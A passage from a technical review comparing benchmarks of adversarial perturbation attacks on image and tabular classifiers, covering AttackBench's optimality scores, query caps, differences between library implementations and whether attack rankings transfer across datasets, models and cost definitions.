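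Scionis and colleagues use the same idea to score defences. For each input, they take the largest distance that a set of attacks found across the various models. These largest distances define a reference defence, and the Defense Optimality Index is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the reference defence's curve. By the capped-distance formula, this equals the model's mean distance divided by the mean of the largest distances. Because a larger area is better for a defence, the index uses the areas directly, without subtracting them from a box. Inputs that are already misclassified therefore stay in the calculation and lower the defence's score, which seems right for a measure of the model itself.

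### What the reference does to the ranking

On a single model with a fixed cut-off, the reference does not affect which attack ranks higher.

The gap between an attack and the reference is the difference between two areas:

$$\text{gap}_a = \text{AUREC}_a(\varepsilon_0) - \text{AUREC}_{*}(\varepsilon_0)$$

The second term is the same for every attack, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\text{gap}_A - \text{gap}_B = \text{AUREC}_A(\varepsilon_0) - \text{AUREC}_B(\varepsilon_0)$$

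Replacing one reference with another adds the same constant to every gap. In the example, the area under the lower envelope is 3.333 and the area under the per-sample minimum is 3, so the switch adds 0.333 to both gaps:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the attack's own curve | 4.000 | 3.667 |
| Gap to the lower envelope | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Gap to the per-sample minimum | 1.000 | 0.667 |

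B leads by the same amount in each row. Turning the gap into an optimality score doesn't change the order either. If *S* is the area that the reference removes from the box, ρ(0)ε0 − AUREC\*(ε0), then the score is

$$\xi_a = 1 - \frac{\text{gap}_a}{S}$$

*S* is positive and the same for every attack on that model, so a larger gap always means a lower score. Sheatsley and colleagues would therefore get the same ranking in any single run, over a fixed range of budgets, from the area under each attack's own curve, without using the envelope.

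The reference gives the area a scale. We can't tell from an area of 3.667 alone whether B is close to the best known result, but a score of 0.778 means that B misses 22% of the saving that the pool achieved. The ratio between two attacks' gaps also depends on the reference. A's gap is twice B's when we measure from the lower envelope, but only one and a half times B's when we measure from the per-sample minimum, so it would be a mistake to describe A as "twice as far from optimal" without naming the reference.

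The reference can still affect the order in two ways. If a new attack finds a smaller perturbation for the hardest input, the cut-off ε0 may fall, and all distances above the new cut-off then count the same. The reference can also affect the order through averaging over several models.

### Averaging over models

Cinà and colleagues don't want to rank attacks on one model, because someone could tailor an attack to that model and get a high score with a method that works poorly elsewhere. They therefore take the mean of an attack's optimality scores over a set of models *M*, and call it global optimality:

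$$\bar{\xi}_a = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \xi_{a,m}$$

An attack's mean score across models also lies between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 only if the attack matches the reference on every model. Scionis and colleagues use the same mean and call it the global AOI.

If areas were averaged without first being converted into scores, the models with the largest distances would largely decide the ranking, which is the problem of units again. Suppose the example's model has a sturdier counterpart on which every distance is ten times as large, so that A needs 10, 50 and 60. A's gap to the per-sample minimum is 1 on the original model and 10 on the sturdier one, so the average gap is 5.5, and ten elevenths of it comes from the sturdier model. Yet A does equally well on both models relative to what is possible, and its optimality score is 0.667 on each.

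Cinà and colleagues describe the effect as a milder penalty on robust or accurate models, where attacks have a harder job, and a harsher one on vulnerable models. This is true if the curves have the same shape and differ only in scale, as they do here, but not in general. The penalty for a gap is the gap divided by *S*, and with all inputs initially correct, *S* is the cut-off minus the average reference distance. The example's model has reference distances of 1, 2 and 6. Suppose a second model has the same clean accuracy and cut-off, but reference distances of 5, 5.5 and 6. The second model is clearly more robust, but its *S* is only 0.5, compared with 3 for the first. The penalty for a gap of 0.25 is therefore 0.5 on the second model and 0.083 on the first. If a model's inputs all break at about the same budget, the penalty for overshooting is severe, however robust the model is.

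Because *S* comes from the reference, the argument about a constant that cancels no longer settles the order once several models are involved. The difference between two attacks' global scores is

$$\bar{\xi}_A - \bar{\xi}_B = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \frac{\text{AUREC}_{B,m} - \text{AUREC}_{A,m}}{S_m}$$

The reference areas cancel in the numerator, but each model's difference is still weighted by 1/*S*. If the reference improves on one model and the cut-off stays the same, *S* increases for that model and reduces its weight. A third attack can therefore change the order of two others whose results have stayed the same.

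The scores for two ℓ0 attacks on CIFAR-10, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) and VFGA, show how the average works. The five models include one with a certified defence, which has a mathematical guarantee of robustness, and two that used adversarial training, which means they learned from adversarial examples.

| Model | FMN | VFGA |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5 | 66.9 |
| Certified defence | 84.5 | 94.3 |
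| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 83.4 | 74.2 |
| Obscured gradients | 92.8 | 87.5 |
| Adversarial training with extra generated data | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| Global optimality | 85.3 | 80.2 |

With the five models weighted equally, FMN has the higher average. It wins on four of them, but VFGA is almost ten points better on the certified one. VFGA would come out ahead if the certified model had about 47% of the weight and the other four shared the rest equally. Someone who tests mainly certified defences would have good reason to use such weights.

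Equal weighting assumes that a point lost matters equally on every model, and that the chosen models are a fair sample of those a tester will meet. The second assumption is hard to justify for most collections, since researchers tend to take whatever models are publicly available. Of the 30 defences Scionis and colleagues gathered, 22 used adversarial training against only ℓ∞ perturbations. Averaging ℓ2 scores with equal weights over such a collection mostly measures how well attacks do against models trained to resist a different kind of perturbation.

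## Which attacks come closest to the reference under equal conditions?

Comparing optimality scores is fair only if every attack had the same chance to find small perturbations. AttackBench therefore runs all attacks on the same models and images, with at most 2,000 queries per image. This allows 1,000 iterations for an attack that computes one prediction and one gradient per iteration. Several earlier attack papers use the same limit, and Cinà and colleagues consider it enough for the algorithms to converge.

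### Counting queries without changing the attack

AttackBench enforces the limit with a wrapper around the model, because enforcing it inside each attack would have meant editing over a hundred pieces of other people's code and risking new bugs each time. The attack calls the wrapper as if it were the model, and the wrapper returns the model's predictions and gradients while counting the forward and backward passes. It keeps a separate count for each image, because images in the same batch can reach the limit at different times.

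Once an image has used up its 2,000 queries, the wrapper reports the correct class on every forward pass, whatever the model predicts, and returns a gradient of zero on every backward pass. The attack can then finish without crashing, but it registers no more successes, and the zero gradient gives it no direction to move in. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation from each run.

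Cinà and colleagues left every attack except CW at its default settings. Most versions of CW take 10,000 steps by default and repeat the whole run to balance the two parts of the loss. To stay within the limit, they shortened CW so that all its runs together use 2,000 queries.

### Searching for the smallest budget

To get a distance from a fixed-budget attack, AttackBench runs it ten times on each image with different budgets. The first budget is 100 under ℓ0, 10 under ℓ1, 1 under ℓ2 and 1/255 under ℓ∞. AttackBench halves the budget after a success and doubles it after a failure, until it has found one budget that works and one that doesn't. It uses the remaining runs for a binary search between these two.

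Suppose an attack can fool the model on some image with any ℓ2 budget of at least 0.3. It succeeds at 1 and 0.5, then fails at 0.25. After these three runs, the smallest successful budget is known to lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and the seven remaining runs narrow that interval to a width of about 0.002. The search is less precise when the smallest successful budget is far from the starting point. Under ℓ∞, if that budget is 20/255, it takes six runs to bracket it between 16/255 and 32/255, and the last four narrow the interval to a width of 1/255.

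Some fixed-budget attacks were among the best, even though they have less computation for each perturbation budget. Their ten runs share 2,000 queries, which leaves roughly 100 iterations per run, while a minimum-norm attack can put 1,000 iterations into one continuous search.

### Models, attacks and a miscounted total

The test data are all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 random ImageNet images. The five CIFAR-10 models are the ones in the comparison of FMN and VFGA above. The four ImageNet models are an undefended network and three that used adversarial training. The attack code comes from six public libraries (AdvLib, FoolBox, Art, TorchAttacks, CleverHans and DeepRobust) and from the attacks' original implementations.

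The 102 implementations are the sum over the four norms (6 + 21 + 42 + 33), so one library's version of an attack counts once for each norm it supports. Running all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models gives 510 experiments. For ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues dropped attacks that had done poorly on CIFAR-10 and kept 6, 10, 9 and 10 for the four norms. Running these 35 on four models gives 140 experiments.

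The total should then be 650, but the paper states 815. The version published at AAAI repeats all three numbers without explaining the difference. The CIFAR-10 results in the extended version's appendix agree with the lower total. For instance, they list 42 scores per model under ℓ2. The difference of 165 equals the number of ℓ∞ experiments on CIFAR-10 (33 × 5), so perhaps someone added those twice. The mistake doesn't affect the scores.

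The smaller ImageNet pool affects the scores because it can make the reference looser and so easier for each attack to match. The scores below are mostly higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't show that the attacks work better on ImageNet.

### The leading attacks

These are the three attacks with the highest global optimality for each norm, as percentages:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
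|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, APGDt 94.8 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, APGDt 92.2 | DDN 98.6, APGDt 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | APGDt 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

Four of these are minimum-norm attacks that adjust the perturbation size as they run: Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), FMN, Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD), and σ-zero, which is specific to ℓ0. APGD and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) are fixed-budget attacks that rely on the search over budgets. APGDt runs APGD towards several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

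No attack reached 100%, so on each dataset even the highest-scoring attack missed some smaller perturbations that other attacks found. Cinà and colleagues take this as a reason to combine attacks when testing a defence.

σ-zero is the clearest winner, 13 points ahead of FMN on CIFAR-10, but the ℓ0 pool contains only six attacks. With such a large lead in a small pool, σ-zero probably supplies most of the reference distances itself, so its score largely compares it with its own results. Its score of 98.4 shows that the other five attacks rarely beat it, but is weaker evidence that it finds nearly the smallest perturbations possible.

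Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD are practically tied on average, but their scores differ widely on some models. Their averages, recomputed from the scores for each model, differ by about 0.02 points. DDN leads by 7.6 points on the model with a certified defence, and APGD leads by 9.6 on the one that obscures its gradients.

DDN's first place also depends on the version used. FoolBox's version and an AdvLib variant labelled "DDN-NQ" both score 92.9, but AdvLib's ordinary DDN averages 88.5, which would put it outside the top five. "NQ" probably stands for "no quantisation", meaning the attack doesn't round pixels to the 256 brightness levels of a normal image file. If so, the difference of about four points in optimality comes from this rounding, which is needed to save the altered image as a normal file.

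FAB is missing from the top five under ℓ2 because of a single model. AdvLib's version scores between 86 and 97 on four of the CIFAR-10 models but only 1.2 on the one with obscured gradients, which brings its average down to 75.4. Without that model its average would be 94.0, second only to DDN. Cinà and colleagues included the model on purpose, to test attacks against misleading gradients. The low score matters to testers who may face such defences, but against other defences FAB is much better than its rank suggests.

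A later summary in *Evaluating the Evaluators* lists σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently outperform the rest. This holds only when each attack is used with the right norm. PDPGD ranks first under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, but averages 75.9 under ℓ2 and only 39.3 under ℓ0.

### Speed against rank

Attacks can differ a lot in run time because the query limit is only a maximum. Under ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD scores 98.0 with a listed run time of 1,086 seconds, while PDPGD scores 97.3 in 339 seconds. Most testers would probably give up 0.7 points to finish in about a third of the time. EAD, an older minimum-norm attack in fifth place, scores 90.7 and takes only 78 seconds because it stops after about 600 queries.

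VFGA also stops early, but with a worse tradeoff between speed and success rate. Under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10, it takes 106 seconds compared with 292 for σ-zero. On ImageNet, it takes 76 seconds compared with 345, but it fools the models on only 63.6% of the images, while σ-zero succeeds on all of them. VFGA could serve as a quick first check, but its failures on ImageNet are weak evidence of a model's robustness.

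Some differences in speed come from the code rather than the algorithm. The search over budgets soon requires a different ε for each image, because the attack succeeds on some images and fails on others. Cinà and colleagues found that AdvLib was the only library whose fixed-budget attacks accept a separate ε for each image in a batch, and that the other libraries are much slower because they lack this feature.

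The two versions of APGDt show how much the implementation can affect runtime. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞, the original code scored 99.5 with 1,366 queries per image, and AdvLib's version scored 99.4 with 1,262. The original took 626 seconds, while AdvLib's took 169. Most of the delay seems to come from how the original code handles batches, so its runtime alone could make the algorithm look slower than it is.

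### Different code for the same attack

Two versions of the same attack can also differ widely in optimality. The table below compares a strong and a weak version of each of several attacks. The CIFAR-10 figures for FMN, PGD and CW are averages of the per-model scores from Cinà and colleagues.

| Attack | Norm and dataset | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | Original, 90.9 | Art, 25.6 |
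| FMN | ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 90.8 | FoolBox, 53.9 |
| PGD | ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | TorchAttacks, 83.0 | AdvLib, 54.7 |
| CW | ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 81.8 | Art, 69.4 |
| APGD | ℓ2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9 | Original, 36.2 |
| APGD | ℓ∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0 | Original, 39.1 |

Cinà and colleagues trace the first gap to random restarts. Art's APGD starts from five random points by default, and the original starts from one. The extra restarts are meant to strengthen the attack, but they weaken it when the number of queries is limited. If all five run in full, each budget in the search takes about 1,000 queries instead of 200, so the limit allows only two budgets. After that, the wrapper returns only failures, and the search never reaches the smaller budgets.

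The restarts are probably not the whole explanation. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, Art's APGD scores only 12 under ℓ1 but 95.8 under ℓ2, and the restart setting doesn't appear to be specific to ℓ1. The step itself might also be a cause. The standard ℓ1 step puts the entire change into the one pixel value with the largest gradient, which works poorly because that value soon reaches its limit of 0 or 1. The original ℓ1 version of APGD spreads each step over many values. Art's code may not do this, which would explain why it does so much worse under ℓ1. Running Art's version with a single restart would show how much of the gap remains.

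The explanation for ImageNet is also incomplete. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original APGD minimises negative cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib's version uses the difference of logits ratio. But the losses also differ on CIFAR-10, where the original is slightly ahead under ℓ2, with 92.9 against 90.8. To explain the gap, negative cross-entropy would have to do no harm on the five CIFAR-10 models but lower the score by 60 points on the four ImageNet models. This is possible, since ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR-10 only ten, but nobody seems to have tested it by swapping the losses. The appendix gives scores for individual models only for CIFAR-10, so we can't tell whether one ImageNet model accounts for most of the gap.

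The paper is also inconsistent about this result. In its text, the original APGD scores 36.2% under ℓ2 on ImageNet, but its ranking of the best attacks groups the original with AdvLib's version at 95.9%, as giving the same or very similar results. The ℓ∞ ranking lists only AdvLib's version, which fits the text. Anyone relying on the ℓ2 figure should rerun both versions.

FoolBox's version of FMN is much weaker than the AdvLib and original versions under ℓ2, which seems to have gone unremarked. The three versions agree to within 0.1 points on every CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞, and they also match under ℓ1. Early stopping can't be the only cause of the ℓ2 gap. FoolBox's version made fewer queries than the others on some models, but on the certified model it used the full 2,000 and still scored 34.8, compared with 85.2 for AdvLib's. The agreement under the other norms shows that the score is stable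 when the code does the same thing, so the ℓ2 gap is unlikely to be noise.

Art's version of CW scores lower than AdvLib's because it wastes computation. The loss depends on the difference between two class scores, and one backward pass can give the gradient of that difference, but Art's code computes the two gradients separately. On the undefended model under ℓ2, Art's version completed 475 forward passes before reaching the query limit and scored 84.8, while AdvLib's completed 999 and scored 96.0. Art's version also took slightly longer to run, so the query limit does not put it at an unfair disadvantage here.

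Cinà and colleagues found several implementations that crash, which a tester would probably notice. For instance, FoolBox's FMN crashes under ℓ0, and the original code of the Brendel-Bethge attack (BB) crashes unless all its starting points are already misclassified. Implementations that run normally but return needlessly large perturbations are more dangerous. Art's ℓ1 version of APGD fooled the models on 98.8% of the images without a budget limit, so a tester could hardly detect the problem from its success rate.

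Cinà and colleagues observe that the highest-ranked versions tend to come from AdvLib, FoolBox or the original authors, but the table also includes weak versions from each of these sources. No library is reliable for every attack, so it makes more sense to check an attack's score under the relevant norm than to choose a library by reputation.

### What the top attacks have in common

Most of the top attacks change the gradient before using it. Cinà and colleagues point out that they either rescale it to a chosen length or replace it with the step that would lower the loss fastest within a limited distance. Either way, the gradient's raw size no longer determines how far the attack moves. This helps because that size can vary enormously between images and models, and an attack that moves in proportion to a tiny gradient barely moves, even if the gradient points in a good direction.

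None of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. Some reduce the step on a set schedule, and APGD reduces it when the loss stops improving. Large steps get the attack across the decision boundary quickly, and small ones then let it settle close to it, which a low distance requires. The choice of optimiser seems to matter less. Adam and momentum, two common additions to plain gradient descent, appear only occasionally among the leaders.

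These patterns are plausible, but they come from comparing complete attacks that differ in many ways. BIM ranks third under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, with 94.6, even though its step size is fixed. The search over budgets may partly compensate for the fixed step, since each new run starts with a different ε. Isolating the effect of a shrinking step would require adding it to BIM and changing nothing else.

### Algorithm, defaults or query cap?

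All three affect the score, and AttackBench doesn't separate them. It compares implementations, each run with its default settings and at most 2,000 queries per image. This is the right comparison for someone about to download and run an attack, since few users change the defaults, but it is less suitable for deciding which algorithm is best.

A high score is better evidence about an algorithm than a low one. If any version of an attack scores well, the algorithm must be capable of it, at least on those models, but a low score could come from a bug, an unsuitable default or too few queries. Art's APGD scored 25.6, which is almost no evidence about APGD itself, because other code for the attack reached 90.9. We can't make this check for an attack with only one available version. It therefore makes sense to rank algorithms by their best version, as the published top five roughly does, although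 that version may still have poor defaults.

The effect of the query cap is harder to judge. It probably affects CW most, since CW was designed for far longer runs. CW's score reflects a drastically shortened run and might well rise with 20,000 queries. DeepFool and VFGA stop with most of their queries unused, so a higher limit would not help them unless their stopping rules changed. Scionis and colleagues found that some attacks in their pool needed only 100 or 200 queries, because further optimisation seldom improved the result, and they criticise AttackBench for giving every attack the same allowance.

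"Equal conditions" in AttackBench therefore means an equal maximum. A different maximum could change the order, and the ranking doesn't show where that would happen. Regular records of each attack's best distance, like those Scionis and colleagues kept, would show this.

The team behind the benchmark also has a stake in the results, because its members helped create the leading attacks for two of the four norms. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio helped invent σ-zero, and Rony and Ben Ayed helped invent DDN and wrote AdvLib. There is no sign that this distorted the scores. The code is public, the attacks ran with their default settings, and AdvLib's own ℓ2 version of PGD did badly. But researchers tend to design attacks around the budgets they normally use, and three of the four papers that Cinà and colleagues cite for the 1,000-step budget are by members of the same team. The ranking would be much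 more convincing if an unrelated group replicated it with a different budget.

### Additions since the first ranking

*Evaluating the Evaluators* describes the leaderboard as continuously updated. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor report 20 attacks and 102 implementations, the same figures as in the 2024 paper. These figures do not include any attacks that others may have submitted since.

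In 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the score with a new attack of their own, APGDmin. Four of them (Pintor, Demontis, Biggio and Roli) had also worked on AttackBench, so this isn't independent adoption. APGDmin addresses the main inefficiency in how AttackBench handles APGD, which is that every budget requires a separate run.

APGDmin changes the budget during a single run. It first uses the gradient to estimate each image's distance to the decision boundary and sets that image's budget accordingly. The budget then shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far when the attack succeeds and grows when it fails. These adjustments get smaller as the run goes on. At set checkpoints, the attack halves its step size and restarts from the best adversarial example it has found.

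Scionis and colleagues used the score mainly to divide a limited number of queries among several attacks that run together, rather than to rank single attacks. APGDmin received a share under all three norms it supports, with both the cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio losses, so neither loss made the other redundant. DDN, the ℓ2 leader in AttackBench, was in the pool but received no queries.

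## Do attack rankings hold for other data, models and costs?

AttackBench ranks attacks on nine photograph classifiers under a single query limit. Someone who defends a malware detector, or who has far less computing time, needs to know whether the same attacks would still rank highest. Sheatsley and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 with their 576 recombined attacks. They ranked the attacks by the area between each robustness curve and the lower envelope. Then they changed the dataset, the model or the definition of cost, ranked them again, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

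### The data and the models

Four of the seven datasets are tables of measurements and three are collections of images:

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Values per input |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Web pages, as phishing or legitimate | 48 |
| NSL-KDD | Network traffic, to detect intrusions | 41 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Network traffic, in a newer collection | 48 |
| MalMem | Memory contents of harmless programs and malware | 58 |
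| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small pictures of clothing | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs | 3,072 |

The attacks targeted two models for each dataset, an ordinary one and one trained on adversarial examples generated by PGD. Most of these networks are small, so the results describe fairly simple models of that time. The phishing model has a single hidden layer of 15 neurons, the MNIST model has two convolutional layers, and only the CIFAR-10 model is deep.

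Each attack again ran for 1,000 iterations in each of ten trials, although the vast majority converged in fewer than 100. Rankings agreed closely across trials, so a large difference in rankings between two datasets is unlikely to be noise.

In the malware and network traffic experiments, the attacks could change any value in a row of data. Real programs and packets have to obey rules, so an altered row may not correspond to any program or packet that could exist. The attacks were also untargeted, so making a legitimate web page look like phishing counted as a success, although few attackers would want that. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave them to later work.

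### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions of each attack in two rankings. If there are *n* attacks without ties, and *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of attack *i*, the correlation is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here are the ranks of four attacks on four imaginary datasets:

| Attack | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
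|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Correlation with dataset 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | -1 |

On dataset 2, the first two attacks swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. On dataset 3 they add up to 10, so the correlation is zero, and the order on dataset 1 would not help predict the order on dataset 3.

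The statistic weights every position in the ranking equally, but a tester mostly cares about the top. If the ten best of 576 attacks on one dataset ranked last on another, and the remaining 566 kept their order, the correlation would still be 0.90. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that the best attacks stay near the top.

Sheatsley and colleagues published their correlations as heat maps, in which lighter squares mean closer agreement, and described them in words. Their findings therefore mostly compare how closely the rankings agreed, without exact coefficients.

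### Changing the norm or the dataset

On MNIST, attack rankings carried over fairly well within a norm but poorly between norms, and worst between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. This makes sense because being good at changing a few pixels drastically helps little under ℓ∞, which limits how much each pixel changes but not how many pixels change.

Later work supports this finding with stronger attacks. Scionis and colleagues divided 4,000 queries per image among the attacks in their pool, separately for each norm. FMN and PDPGD were the only two attacks that could run under all four norms, and their shares varied greatly:

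| Attack | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 200 | 300 | 0 | 800 |
| PDPGD | 600 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

A share of zero means only that other attacks used the queries better, so these numbers don't rank the attacks. They do show that an attack can be worth running under one norm and redundant under another.

How well attack rankings carried over between datasets depended on the norm. Excluding CIFAR-10, Sheatsley and colleagues found close agreement under ℓ0 and moderate agreement under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, agreement depended on the type of data. The rankings for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST matched each other almost perfectly, as did those for the two network-traffic datasets, but the image rankings matched the traffic rankings less well. The phishing and malware rankings were somewhat closer to the traffic rankings than to the image rankings.

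The CIFAR-10 ranking didn't match any other dataset's ranking under any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the number of values per input, which is about four times as high for CIFAR-10 as for MNIST. This explanation is not very convincing by itself, because MNIST has about 16 times as many values per input as the traffic data, and the rankings for those two datasets still agreed to some extent. The experiment also used a much deeper network for CIFAR-10, so the data and the architecture changed together. Training the same network on smaller greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 images would help separate their effects.

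This result affects how far one can rely on later rankings, because AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* both use only photographs, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AttackBench's top attacks are mostly similar on both datasets, but Cinà and colleagues dropped the weaker attacks before testing on ImageNet, which makes agreement at the top more likely. Neither study tests whether these attacks would also lead on phishing or malware data, and the CIFAR-10 mismatch is a reason to doubt that they would.

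### From ordinary to adversarially trained models

Sheatsley and colleagues found that adversarial training changed some rankings drastically, especially under ℓ2 on MalMem, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the most extreme case, the ten best ℓ2 attacks on the ordinary MNIST model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one.

Ten attacks drawn at random would have a median rank of around 288, so the attacks that ranked highest on the ordinary model did considerably worse than a random selection on the robust one. A tester who chose attacks by their results on the ordinary model and then used them to evaluate the defence would probably have overestimated its robustness. This is a single example, picked because it was extreme, and the paper doesn't list the ranks for every dataset and norm. Still, it shows that an attack's record on undefended models can be a poor guide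 to its strength against a defence.

AttackBench later produced similar reversals with standard implementations, such as FAB's very low score on the CIFAR-10 model with obscured gradients.

*Adversarial Frontiers* gives a more reassuring result on a narrower question. Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations of attacks on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The average optimality scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points under every norm and at every query limit. This stability was easier to achieve because all 30 models were published defences for image classifiers, so no combination was chosen on ordinary models and then tested on robust ones. The scores also belong to groups of attacks, where one attack can succeed when another fails, so a group's score can stay the same even if the ranking of its members changes.

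### Adding time to distance

A perturbation's size says nothing about the work needed to find it. Some attacks search for good settings as they run, and others compute the model's full Jacobian, which takes more work the more classes there are. Sheatsley and colleagues considered it unrealistic to assume that attackers have unlimited computing power, so they extended the budget to include time:

$$B(p, \theta, x) = \ell_p(x) + \theta \cdot T(x)$$

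Here ℓp(*x*) is the size of the perturbation and *T*(*x*) is the computing time needed to find the adversarial example. The weight θ sets how much time counts relative to perturbation size. At θ = 0 time is ignored, as in most evaluations. They describe θ = 2 as an attacker who cares twice as much about speed as about distance. They raised θ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and re-ranked all the attacks at each value.

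On MNIST, the effect of counting time depended on the norm. Under ℓ0, giving time any weight produced rankings that had little in common with the usual one. Under ℓ2, the rankings diverged gradually as θ rose. Under ℓ∞, the same attacks did well at every θ, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that the ℓ∞ attacks already differed so much in distance, largely because the change of variables made many of them worse, that differences in time may have been too small to change the order.

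Rankings for different datasets also became less alike as θ rose, except under ℓ0, where θ had little effect on their similarity. This is consistent with the MNIST result, because counting time can reorder the ℓ0 attacks in roughly the same way on every dataset, which keeps the rankings similar.

A higher θ made the ℓ2 rankings on ordinary and robust models more similar, but this may not mean that the attacks find small perturbations equally well on both. If the models have the same architecture, an attack takes about the same time per step on each. As time counts for more, both rankings increasingly sort the attacks by speed, which can make them agree. Speed can't be the whole explanation, though, because a higher θ made the ℓ0 rankings less similar, particularly on images.

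The formula has a basic difficulty, which is that distance and time have different units. Suppose attack A finds a perturbation of size 0.2 in 0.1 seconds, while attack B finds one of size 0.1 in 0.3 seconds. With θ = 0.7, their costs on this computer and on one that is twice as fast are:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original computer | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.31 | A |
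| Computer twice as fast | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.235 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.205 | B |

New hardware reverses the order of the two attacks, even though neither has changed. Measuring time in milliseconds would make distance practically irrelevant at the same θ. "Twice as much" is therefore meaningful only once distance and time are on a common scale, which the definition doesn't specify. Sheatsley and colleagues ran every attack on the same machine and in the same framework, so comparisons within their study are fair, but another laboratory couldn't apply a result for θ = 1 to its own equipment.

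### A separate limit on queries

AttackBench and Scionis et al. limit the number of queries and report the distance an attack reaches within that limit. They therefore don't have to weigh queries against distance in a single score, and the query count doesn't depend on the computer's speed.

A query cap would also have changed the 2022-23 comparison at θ = 0, where every attack had 1,000 iterations, however much computation an iteration took. An attack that follows the gradient of one loss needs two queries per iteration, one forward pass and one backward pass. On a ten-class dataset, an attack that computes the full Jacobian may need 11 queries, one forward pass and ten backward passes. The second attack can therefore use more than five times as much computation in the same number of iterations.

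The query count treats a forward pass and a backward pass as the same amount of computation, and it leaves out work done outside the model, such as projecting a perturbation back into the permitted region. Under a single cap, an attack that finishes early also scores no better than one that uses every query. Scionis and colleagues solve this last problem by keeping running records.

The weighted sum would make sense for an attacker who knows how much computing time a smaller perturbation is worth, for instance one who pays for computing by the hour and can put a price on a larger perturbation. But Sheatsley and colleagues motivate it with an environment where attacks have to work in real time, which caps the time an attack can take. An attack that exceeds the cap is useless however small its perturbation is, and one that finishes well within it gains nothing from its extra speed.

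### Which parts of an attack make it better?

Because the 576 attacks are built from a shared set of parts, Sheatsley and colleagues could also ask which parts helped. They tested hypotheses such as "cross-entropy is better than the Carlini-Wagner loss when the dataset is Phishing". Each hypothesis compares two options for the same part under one condition: a dataset, a norm with a particular θ, or a particular choice for another part of the attack.

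The design produces 1,690 such hypotheses. For example, two optimisers can be compared on 7 datasets, under 63 combinations of a norm and a θ, and with 14 options for the other parts, for a total of 84 conditions. Four optimisers form six pairs, which gives 504 hypotheses about optimisers, and counting the other parts in the same way brings the total to 1,690. This total requires 21 values of θ, the number in the range from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, although the paper says there are 20.

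They tested each hypothesis with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between matched pairs of results lean consistently in one direction. With 1,690 tests at the common threshold of 0.01, about 17 would look significant by chance even if no option were better than any other. They therefore divided 0.01 by 1,690 and required a p-value below roughly 0.000006. Of the 1,690 hypotheses, 1,536 met this stricter threshold.

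A difference can pass the threshold and still be small, because with so many attacks and trials even a modest advantage gives a tiny p-value. In attacks without the change of variables, cross-entropy was significantly better than the Carlini-Wagner loss, yet it had the smaller area in only 61% of the paired comparisons.

The clearest result was that the change of variables, the formula that keeps pixels between 0 and 1, made attacks worse under all 86 conditions. Three of those conditions ignore computing time, so the formula's extra computation can't be the only reason.

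The optimisers appear to rank in almost the same order under every condition, with Adam first and the backward method from FAB last. Adam won 50% of the 503 significant comparisons, plain gradient descent won 33% and Momentum Best Start won 16%. Adam and plain gradient descent each appear in only three of the six pairs of optimisers, so 50% is the most Adam could have won, and a third is what plain gradient descent would win if it lost only to Adam.

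By a similar count, ℓ∞ steps probably beat ℓ2 steps in every direct comparison under an ℓ2 budget. The reported figure is 21 wins in 42 significant comparisons, but there is only one direct comparison for each θ, or 21 in all. The other 21 probably involved ℓ0 steps.

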